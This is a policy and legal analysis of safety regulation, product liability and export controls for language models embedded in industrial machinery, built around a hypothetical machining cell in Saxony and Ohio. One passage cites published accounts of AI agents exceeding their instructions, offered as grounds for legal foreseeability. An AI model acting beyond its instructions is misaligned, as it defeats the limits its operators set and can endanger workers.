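Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a trained model's complex behaviour is a form of evolution that took place during training and appears in operation. On this interpretation, most machine-learning components in safety functions would count as self-evolving, including frozen ones and those built on foundation models. Intertek sells the kind of assessment that this interpretation would make compulsory for more products.

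Other wording in the regulation suggests the opposite. Annex III, as quoted by the machine safety firm IBF Solutions, requires manufacturers to consider hazards that might arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, which seems to describe behaviour that changes after sale. CEMA, the European farm machinery association, similarly reads the duty as requiring the risk assessment to account for how the machine will behave once it is on the market, particularly where it moves and what tasks it performs. The manufacturer must also ensure that the machine stores data each time the software of a safety function makes a decision.

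Intertek could argue more strongly from the rule's purpose. Uncertainty about how to assess new technologies is one ground on which the European Union can make outside assessment compulsory for a category of machinery. That uncertainty is as great for a frozen neural network as for one that keeps learning, because an assessor cannot read either network's behaviour from its weights. On balance, the narrower reading fits the rule's wording better, but a manufacturer that relied on it would take a legal risk, and outside assessment is probably the safer choice for a frozen model that performs a safety function.

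If a machine relies on paid access to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can change the machine's behaviour after sale by replacing the model. This is a further puzzle because the model did not change itself and the machine builder did not intend the change.

Connecting a machine to an outside server also brings it under the regulation's rules on connectivity. According to *Converging Safety and Security* (2026), a paper on wireless communication in factories, these rules require that connections not lead to hazardous situations, particularly when something outside the machine can influence its behaviour. The paper explains that the draft standard prEN 50742 sets out technical measures to stop anyone corrupting safety-related data and control functions. A shop that calls a remote model would need to consider forged or altered commands as well as the model's own mistakes. Running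 the model on a computer beside the cell removes much of the tampering risk.

### The 2026 amendment to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also contains requirements for AI in machinery, which would have applied alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changes how the two laws fit together:

1. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products in Section A. For those in Section B, only a few provisions apply directly, and the product law has to supply the rest. The amendment moves machinery from Section A to Section B.
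2. The AI Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk. That classification applies from 2 August 2028.
3. The European Commission must write AI requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions for use, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The deadline for them to apply is again 2 August 2028.
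4. Until there are harmonised standards or common specifications for AI under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can follow the AI Act's own. Authorities must then presume that its product meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 25 of the AI Act, which covers the help that model suppliers owe to firms building on their models. The Commission might include something similar anyway, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

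The Machinery Regulation will start to apply about 18 months before the deadline for the AI requirements. During that time manufacturers still have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements, as EUROGIP stresses, and its rules on self-evolving behaviour also apply. Member states may let firms test high-risk systems in real factories, under a plan agreed with the authorities.

#### When a model counts as a safety component

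An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component or itself a product covered by the machinery law, and that law must require a third-party conformity assessment for the product concerned.

Recital 7, in the amendment's explanatory preamble, seems to narrow considerably what counts as a safety component. An AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, automation, convenience or performance optimisation do not qualify. The provider, here the firm that supplies the finished AI system, states the system's purpose in the instructions and sales material. If this were the whole rule, an integrator could largely avoid the safety-component classification by calling its product an assistant.

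The binding articles go further, because the amended definition also covers any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", whatever the component's purpose. Article 6 excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of assistance, automation and similar tasks, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That exception does not mention property, so the status of an automation system that could wreck a spindle without hurting anyone is less clear.

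The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment before the amendment, explain how to apply the two halves of the definition. The evidence of purpose is what the provider writes about the system. The evidence of danger is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail, including through wrong outputs, late responses and errors caused by an unexpected input format. The danger has to be real in the particular product, not merely theoretical. The first three rows below are the Commission's examples, and the last two apply the same tests to the machining cell.

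| AI system | Meant to reduce a risk? | Could its failure endanger people? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently | No | Yes, if the design allows carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes |
| Software that sets heating times from household habits | No | No | No |
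| Chat interface that writes clamping pressures | No | Yes, through a loose workpiece | Probably |
| Chat interface that only explains alarms | No | Perhaps, if workers act on a wrong explanation | Uncertain |

A chat interface that writes clamping pressures would probably still fall outside the high-risk rules because it would not meet the second test. The Machinery Regulation does not list ordinary metal lathes among the machines subject to special assessment procedures, and its category for self-evolving systems covers only those that ensure safety functions. It does list some metal presses that workers load by hand. The Commission's draft treats listed machines as meeting the second test even when the manufacturer can avoid assessment by an outside body by following harmonised standards. The same model with the same faults could therefore be high-risk on a press but not on a lathe.

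This can make sense, since a press that closes on a worker's hand is a well-known cause of serious injury. But the lists reflect the machine's hazards before anyone added a model, and don't account for how much control the model has or how often it makes mistakes.

#### The case for and against the change

German machine builders and the German government backed moving machinery to Section B. The main reasons given in Recital 42 are that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap and that the machinery sector has particular needs. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should no longer have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then assess the complete machine, including that component, under the Machinery Regulation. Combining the assessments could save money and also improve safety, because a team that assesses the model and the clamp together is more likely to notice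 a dangerous interaction between them than two teams with separate checklists.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes that the change was proposed at short notice and long remained contentious. One objection is that it exchanges requirements already in law for a promise to write new ones, which the Commission could adapt well to machinery or could weaken. EUROGIP likewise says that the effect will depend on the precise content of the delegated acts. Another objection is that machinery inspectors know guards and brakes better than training data. The AI Act would have raised the same staffing problem, though, and the amendment mentions delays in setting up national authorities for the Act.

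A single assessment seems better if the Commission carries over the full substance. Omitting supplier cooperation is a poor start, because a machine builder that cannot get information from a model's developer will struggle to do a thorough assessment under any law.

### The United States: workplace duties and voluntary guidance

In the United States, federal law places the main safety duty on the employer, and there is no general equivalent of the European conformity assessment for industrial machines. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this duty and more specific rules, including one that requires guards against dangers such as rotating parts and flying chips. OSHA has no standard specifically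 for robots or for language models that control machinery.

A hazard usually counts as "recognized" if the employer or its industry knows about it. Lathe operators know that a loose workpiece can kill, but fewer people know how a language model might cause a workpiece to come loose. An employer could argue that it had no reason to expect a model to cause such an accident, but that argument becomes less likely to succeed as warnings accumulate.

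Voluntary standards fill in much of the detail. R15.06, the American version of the robot standard, adopts the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. It is binding only if a local rule or a contract, such as a customer's purchase agreement, requires compliance. However, OSHA can use industry standards as evidence that a hazard is widely known.

The joint guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued in December 2025 has a similar status. It is voluntary, so it creates no duty to file an assessment or wait for approval. In four principles, the agencies ask operators of industrial systems to understand AI and its risks, consider whether a use of AI is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance's advice against using language models for safety decisions is clearer than anything in the European machinery law.

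The guidance may have a greater effect indirectly, because after an accident a lawyer or an inspector could ask why a company ignored a public warning from nine government agencies. But it is mainly for operators of critical infrastructure, and a small machine shop may never have heard of it.

### The machining cell under both systems

Suppose the shop is in Saxony and the integrator installs the chat interface after 20 January 2027. The model does not perform a safety function, so it needs no outside assessment, whichever side of the argument about frozen weights is right. It would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act either. But the machine builder's original assessment covered the cell without the model, so the remaining question is whether adding it counts as a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation.

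Under that rule, a digital change to an existing machine can be as significant as a physical one. For the change to count as substantial, three things must be true:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
- it makes necessary either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

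The interface clearly meets the first condition, and probably the second, because a misread request could loosen the clamp. The third depends on an engineering judgement. If the cell needs a new minimum-pressure stop in its safety circuit, the modification is substantial, and whoever makes it takes on the manufacturer's obligations, including a new conformity assessment. If a fixed limit in the ordinary PLC program is enough, the modification is not substantial and the original assessment remains valid.

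The integrator would normally be the first to make this judgement, and it has no functional-safety engineer on its staff. The rule also creates an awkward incentive, because an integrator that overlooks the danger avoids the full assessment it would have to pay for if it recognised the danger and decided to add a safety function. The legal test is what protection the change makes necessary, whatever the integrator believes, but in practice an authority might look into it only after an accident.

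German workplace law still requires the shop, as an employer, to assess the risks to its workers, and the Machinery Regulation allows such national rules. But the shop may be unable to assess these risks, because it knows little about the model and may not know that the permitted pressure range is too wide for some parts.

In Ohio, the shop must protect its workers from flying workpieces, and OSHA could cite it if the guard proved inadequate. No federal machinery law requires the integrator to assess the cell before handing it over. The shop could require an assessment in the contract, using R15.06 for the robot and the agencies' guidance for the model, if it knew about them.

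The European system is formally stronger because it gives the integrator a legal reason to ask whether its change is substantial, and a definite set of obligations if it is. Even so, both shops could start using the interface without anyone having tested every setting the model can write. This could happen in Saxony if the integrator decided, rightly or wrongly, that the change was minor, and in Ohio because nobody has to ask whether the change is substantial before the first shift.

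The rules do not show how often integrators make this judgement, whether they write it down, or how many of them get it wrong. Accident records might show this. The European Union requires member states to report injuries, close calls and safety defects every five years from July 2025, so the next regular round is due in July 2030. The states organise these reports by category of machinery, so an accident on a lathe might not appear unless a government was already concerned that lathes were missing from the list. States are also not required to report whether a language model had set the clamp.

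## Who is legally responsible when an embedded model fails

Liability law determines who pays after an accident, and the prospect of paying can lead a firm to make checks that no safety rule requires. In the European Union, a new directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving carelessness. In the United States, similar claims depend on state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Under both systems, the integrator is usually the easiest firm to hold liable for a fault in an embedded model, but it is often the firm least able to pay.

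### The Product Liability Directive and its dates

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. Both impose liability without fault, so a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Reed and colleagues object that placing the full burden on one party in an AI supply chain makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The Directive partly meets this objection by allowing claims against several firms at once.

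Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026", while the old law continued to apply to products from before that date. Neither would have covered products that reached the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closes this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

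Different parts of one machine can therefore come under different laws. The builder of the hypothetical machining cell sold it six years ago, so the 1985 law applies to the cell as sold. An interface that the integrator supplies in 2027 comes under the new law. If the open-weight model inside the interface reached the EU market in mid-2026, its developer could argue that the 1985 law applies to the model. Lawyers disputed whether software alone was a product under that law. The new Directive has no special rule for deciding when a file that people keep downloading reached the market.

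Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Germany's Bundestag then scheduled a vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules for apps, software and AI systems are due to apply in Germany from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

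If a state misses the deadline, its older product liability law stays in force, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. For some months, an injured worker in Austria could have a weaker claim than one in Germany, even if the same integrator supplied both workplaces.

### Software, components and modified machines

Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a local computer or a remote server, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, and this distinction is hard to apply to language models because they are software that produces text. A handbook that printed the wrong clamping pressure would fall outside the Directive. Software that writes the wrong pressure into a PLC seems to fall inside it, because the software itself causes the damage by running. An interface that only explains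 alarms is a harder case, and courts will have to decide whether a wrong explanation is bad information or the output of a defective product.

Two definitions nearly fit the machining cell. A "digital manufacturing file" contains the information needed to make an object on automated machinery, and the European Union gives lathes as an example of such machinery. If a firm used a language model to write a complete lathe program and sold that program, it would be a product in its own right, but a single pressure value probably would not. A "related service" is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. One example is a voice assistant that controls other products, which closely resembles a chat interface that relies on paid access to a model. A related service counts as a component of the product if the product's manufacturer supplied it or agreed to its connection.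 Providing a port where someone could connect the service does not count as agreement.

An injured person can claim from any of these firms:

- the manufacturer of the defective product, which also answers for defective components that it built in or agreed to;
- the manufacturer of a defective component that made the whole product defective;
- the importer or authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU;
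- a firm that substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's involvement and then supplies it or puts it into use.

If several firms are liable, the injured person can demand the full amount from any one of them. A distributor becomes liable itself if it cannot name a liable firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. This could matter when an anonymous account posts a model to a repository, although it is unclear whether a repository would count as a distributor.

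The integrator is liable for the chat interface because the interface is a product and the integrator made it. The developer may also be liable, as the maker of a component. The machine builder is not, because the integrator added the interface years later without the builder's involvement. If adding the interface counts as a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation, the integrator becomes the manufacturer of the modified cell. It is then liable for every defect except those it can trace to a part that the change did not affect, and a new ten-year period for claims begins. So when the integrator judges whether the cell needs a new safety function, it also decides how much of the cell it is liable for.

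The developer has a defence that the integrator lacks. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The developer could argue that language models are known to misread requests sometimes, and that the defect was an interface that let a misread request reach the clamp. This argument would probably succeed in many accidents.

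#### The open-source exemption

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply non-commercially. A manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects, while the original author is not.

This exemption may not protect all developers of open-weight models. Giving a product away can still be a commercial activity, because the definition of supply includes supply free of charge. A university that posts a model for other researchers should be exempt, but a company that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker case. The European Union also describes open-source licences as those that let anyone run, copy, study, change and redistribute the software, but some open-weight licences restrict who may use the model or for what.

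### Proving that a model was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use, including use by a machine operator who loses concentration, and the effect of other products that people can be expected to use alongside it. Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, so an on-screen reminder that the model makes mistakes would not protect the integrator. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

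This standard simplifies the claim against the integrator. It should be enough for the worker's lawyer to show that the interface could set a dangerously low pressure and that nothing stopped it, without explaining why the model misread a sentence.

Getting evidence is still a problem because the logs and test records belong to the integrator. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The defendant cannot refuse disclosure altogether to protect trade secrets, but the court can restrict who sees them.

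The duty to disclose evidence covers only the parties to the case. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a worker who sues only the integrator may never see the developer's test results, which the integrator does not have. A well-advised claimant might therefore sue the developer too, partly to get its documents.

A court must presume that the product was defective if:

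- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, for example because it lacks logging that the law requires;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

A further presumption applies when proving the defect or its link to the injury would be excessively difficult despite disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The European Union names machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the claimant need not explain how the AI system works to establish that difficulty. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with a directive that sets one standard for all states.

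A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This "development risk" defence looks weak for language models because their tendency to misinterpret requests is well known. Finland does not allow the defence, while Germany allows it except for some genetic engineering products.

An integrator that freezes a model to keep its test results valid can still be liable for defects that arise after sale. A manufacturer normally avoids liability for such defects, but not if they come from software still within its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. An integrator that can still send updates to the shop therefore risks liability if it learns that its model confuses two units of pressure and leaves the old version in place.

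### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. If the model wrecks the lathe's spindle or ruins 300 pump housings, the shop has to rely on its contracts or on national law.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against firms that use AI rather than make it. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI agents have since revived calls for such a law, and that Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, sees gaps left by the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026)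 reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back.

The withdrawn proposal matters less for injuries at a machine than the debate suggests, because the Product Liability Directive already covers the integrator and probably the developer. It would have mattered more in cases where the operator used a sound product badly.

### What developers must tell integrators

A firm that will be liable for a model has good reason to want information about it. Two provisions of the EU's AI Act might help the firm get that information.

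Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk AI system and any supplier of a model or other component must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply with the Act. The European Union's 2026 amendment kept an exemption for components published under a free and open-source licence, but this does not cover general-purpose models. On paper, the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model therefore needs a written agreement even with an integrator that simply downloaded it. The amendment also strengthened Article 25(2), which applies when one firm turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must now give that firm technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system was not for high-risk use. Breaches of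 either paragraph can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 25 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, because machinery moved to Section B, and the Commission need not carry the article over into the Machinery Regulation. It must carry over other provisions, including the duty to give the operator clear instructions. The law will therefore require the integrator to inform the operator, but will not require the developer to inform the integrator. A maker of medical devices will have a right to the developer's help that a maker of presses lacks, even if both use the same model.

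Article 53 probably still helps, because it applies to general-purpose models themselves, whatever product they end up in. Since August 2025 it has required developers to keep documentation for firms that want to build on their models, and to give those firms a good understanding of what a model can and cannot do. The required contents include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data, but not the results of tests on machine commands. The developer of a free and open-source model is exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

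The two provisions together may guarantee nothing to an integrator that downloads a small open-weight model and builds it into a machine. The integrator has to rely on whatever the developer chooses to publish.

#### When fine-tuning makes an integrator a model provider

An integrator that changes a model enough becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the integrator cannot find out how much computing power that was, it can use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk.

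A common rule of thumb puts the computing power for training at about six operations per parameter per token, a token being a short piece of text. Suppose the integrator's model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Threshold: one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of manuals, alarm records and notes, three times over: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

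The integrator would need to do roughly 170,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold. Hardly any firm that adapts a model to a machine will come near it, and one that reached it would have to document only its own changes.

Product liability has no such threshold. Even a little fine-tuning can make a model worse at distinguishing parts. The integrator is responsible for the interface as its manufacturer in any case, and a shop that fine-tuned a model for its own use would also count as a manufacturer.

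### The position in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Most states recognise defects in manufacture, in design, and in instructions or warnings. Many require a claimant who alleges a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. This should be easy to show for the chat interface, because the integrator could have designed it to reject any pressure below a minimum for the part in the clamp. It would be far harder to show that the developer could reasonably have designed a better model.

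The first obstacle to a product liability claim is whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, defines products mainly as tangible goods, and Ohio's product liability statute also refers to tangible property. A defect in a machine's built-in software is usually a defect in the machine. An integrator that delivers a computer with the model installed has supplied something tangible, but one that sends a download link might argue that it has not supplied a product.

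A claimant can also sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Lawyers disagree about what is foreseeable with AI. Reed and colleagues cite the argument that many AI errors are not foreseeable unless the system can be explained, which would leave nobody at fault. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not exactly how it comes about. They argue that published accounts of AI agents exceeding their instructions put firms on notice, and that unpredictability becomes part of the risk to guard against. The second view seems stronger for machinery, because any machinist can predict what a loose workpiece will do, even if nobody can predict which sentence the model will misread.

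The component-parts doctrine protects suppliers of general-purpose parts from being held liable just because someone built their sound component into a dangerous product. A supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration and the integration caused the defect. A developer that did not know about the lathe is therefore well protected, while one whose engineers helped design the interface is more exposed. This gives developers a reason to avoid helping with integration, which is the opposite of what Article 25 was meant to encourage.

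#### Cases so far

The court cases that Blycha and colleagues discuss concern other uses of AI. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That case may clarify what care developers owe to people who are not their customers.

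*Benavides v. Tesla* is a closer parallel to an industrial accident. It concerned a fatal crash in Florida in which the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot. In 2025 a jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault and awarded about $243 million against it. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly liable for driver-assistance software even when a human was also at fault. But Tesla both developed the software and built the car, so the jury did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and an integrator.

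### Contracts, licences and insurance

Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes to an injured person. Contracts do determine much of how the firms divide the loss among themselves. Once one firm has paid, its right to recover from the others depends on national law and the terms they agreed.

The usual terms favour the developer:

| Source of the model | Promise about quality | Developer's liability to the integrator | Indemnity |
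|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence | None, the model comes "as is" | None, unless the law requires it | An integrator that offers its own warranty must protect the developers from resulting claims |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 licence | None | None, so far as the law allows | The user covers Meta against third-party claims arising from its use of the model |
| OpenAI's business terms in 2025 | Very limited | Generally capped at the fees of the previous 12 months | OpenAI covers claims that its service infringes intellectual property |

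An integrator that pays $200 a month for access could recover at most $2,400 under a cap of that kind, which would not cover a day in intensive care. An indemnity for copyright claims would not cover an injury. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.1 also prohibits using the model to operate heavy machinery or for most military purposes, though Meta has made exceptions for US national security. An integrator that installed the model on a lathe used for shell bodies could breach the licence as well as being liable for the injury.

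Manufacturers with enough bargaining power can ask for stronger contract terms. In *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, the American law firm Foley describes an inspection tool that begins to miss defects after its vendor updates the model. To find out why, the manufacturer needs a record of the model's components and changes. Foley recommends that contracts require vendors to give notice before a material change reaches production, preserve evidence, allow audits, and impose similar duties on their own suppliers. It adds that a vendor's own statements may not be good enough evidence in serious litigation.

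In Europe, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree with that firm to waive its right to recover compensation from it. The European Union justifies this as support for innovation, and the injured person loses nothing because the manufacturer still has to pay. The waiver would help the 12-person integrator if a machine builder bought its interface as a component, but not if the integrator sold directly to a shop, because there would be no larger manufacturer to absorb the loss. Large developers do not qualify, so an integrator might argue that a waiver in their favour is invalid, but the Directive leaves this to national law.

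Insurance normally fills the gap, but in January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another applies to policies that cover a firm's products and completed work. Verisk's definition covers models that generate text or other responses, which would probably include one that turns a worker's request into a pressure setting.

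Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, and some may sell separate AI cover instead. A small integrator should check its renewal documents for them, because without this cover it would still be liable but have no money to pay claims. The European Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030.

### An injured worker at the machining cell

Suppose the model sets the clamping pressure too low, and the lathe throws a workpiece through the guard and injures a worker. In Saxony, the employer-funded statutory accident insurer pays for treatment, rehabilitation and any disability pension, regardless of who was at fault. In return, the worker generally cannot sue the shop unless it caused the injury intentionally.

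The worker can sue the integrator for losses that the insurer does not cover, such as pain and suffering. The insurer can also pursue the integrator, because the Directive allows claims by anyone who takes over the injured person's rights. If the insurer pays €500,000 and the worker's remaining losses come to €100,000, the integrator, a firm of 12 people, faces claims totalling €600,000.

The integrator might point out that the shop never told it about the thin-walled housings, but under the Directive a third party's failure does not reduce what the integrator owes the worker. The integrator might try to recover a share from the shop afterwards, but this is difficult because German law protects employers. If it claimed against the model developer, the developer could rely on the licence and the component maker's defence. If the integrator becomes insolvent, the accident insurer bears most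 of the cost and the worker may never receive the €100,000. The worker could still sue the developer directly, since no licence can limit an injured person's rights, but would have to show that the model itself was defective.

Ohio's workers' compensation fund pays first, and the worker usually cannot sue the employer for negligence. The worker can sue the integrator, and the fund can seek repayment from whatever the worker recovers. In Ohio, a defendant with half the fault or less generally pays only its own share, whereas in the EU each liable firm owes the full amount. If an Ohio jury assigned 40% of the fault to the integrator and 60% to the employer, the worker could collect only 40% of the damages from the integrator, on top of workers' compensation.

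In both places, the developer is the firm least likely to pay. That may be fair if the interface lacked an obvious limit, since the integrator could have added one cheaply. It is harder to defend if the developer knew of a relevant fault, such as confusion between units, and did not disclose it.

### A defective shell body

Now suppose the loose clamp lets a shell body shift slightly, leaving its wall too thin on one side. The arms manufacturer measures the body on arrival and rejects the batch. Nobody is hurt and only companies lose money, so this is a matter of contract. The shop replaces the shell bodies at its own expense and may try to recover the cost from the integrator, whose contract probably limits its liability. The integrator has little chance of passing the loss on to the developer.

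If the measurements miss the fault and the shell bursts in the gun, a soldier may be injured. A soldier in an EU country would normally receive state compensation first. The soldier, or the state in the soldier's place, could then claim under the Product Liability Directive, which, unlike the Machinery Regulation, does not exclude weapons. They could claim from both the arms manufacturer and the shop that made the defective component. The shop could not blame the manufacturer's design, because the shop's own machining caused the fault.

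The integrator's liability is less clear. Its interface is not part of the shell, but the interface is a product, and its defect contributed to the injury. The European Union's example of a faulty design file that leads to a dangerous 3D-printed object suggests that liability for a production tool can extend to harm caused by the finished item. A court might still decide that one wrong pressure, followed by a failed inspection, is too remote a cause.

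In the United States, a soldier injured on duty cannot sue the federal government, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feres v. United States* (1950). The soldier can sue the arms manufacturer, which may rely on the government contractor defence. The Court established its modern form in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea, and the co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

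1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defence should fail for the shell because its wall is too thin to meet the specification. The arms manufacturer would have to pay and then try to recover from the shop under their contract. The shop could try to recover from the integrator, whose insurance might exclude the claim.

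The government contractor defence could also arise when a contractor delivers a weapon system containing a language model. In *Boyle*, the Court distinguished a feature the government had specified from one that came with a stock helicopter an official had ordered by model number. A general-purpose model bought unmodified looks more like the stock helicopter, because the government did not specify how it should answer a given request. A contractor would have a better case if the military had approved detailed limits on what the model could do and the system had stayed within them.

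The Court added the third condition so that contractors would have no incentive to hide known risks, but the condition does not require them to look for others. An arms manufacturer that has never asked how its subcontractors set their clamps can therefore meet the condition without reporting any danger from those settings.

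## What export controls cover when a model is part of a product

Export controls are government restrictions on sending goods, software and knowledge to other countries or to foreign people. As of December 2026, the US control list for dual-use goods has no entry for AI model weights, but a product that contains a model can still need a licence because of the machine, its chips or the information used to train the model. The law is least clear about the training information. For example, the model in the invented machining cell learned partly from the shop's notes on machining shell bodies. US law may forbid the shop to share those notes with foreigners without permission, even if the interface works correctly and safely.

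### Controls on items and controls on knowledge

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), ordinary commercial goods and some less sensitive military parts. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles such as artillery ammunition and the technical data needed to make or use them.

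| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Main list | Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) | US Munitions List |
| Term for controlled knowledge | "Technology", information necessary to develop, produce or use an item | "Technical data", information required to design, make, operate or repair a defence article |
| Sharing that knowledge with a foreign person inside the US | An export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency | An export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency |
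| A US part inside a foreign product | Control often lapses if US content is below a set share of the value, usually 25% | Control continues, however small the part |

Item controls apply to physical goods, which customs officers can stop at a port. Knowledge is harder to stop. The wall thickness of a shell, for example, can be shared in a drawing, an email or a conversation, and sharing it with a foreign person in any of these ways can be an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export when it happens inside the United States. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Neither regime controls general engineering principles taught in colleges, or information that is already lawfully public.

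The ITAR also cover unfinished products, including machined bodies, once they are clearly identifiable as defence articles. Some ammunition parts are on the Commerce list instead, and a subcontractor usually relies on its customer to say which regime applies. The examples below assume that the arms manufacturer has told the shop in Ohio that the shell drawings are ITAR technical data. A wilful violation of either regime can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

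### Category 4E091 and published weights

BIS gave model weights their own export control entry, ECCN 4E091, in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classed weights as knowledge. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. A companion rule extended the control to some weights that developers produced abroad with US technology. BIS also told US cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if the American subsidiary of a foreign company wants to train such a model and take away the weights.

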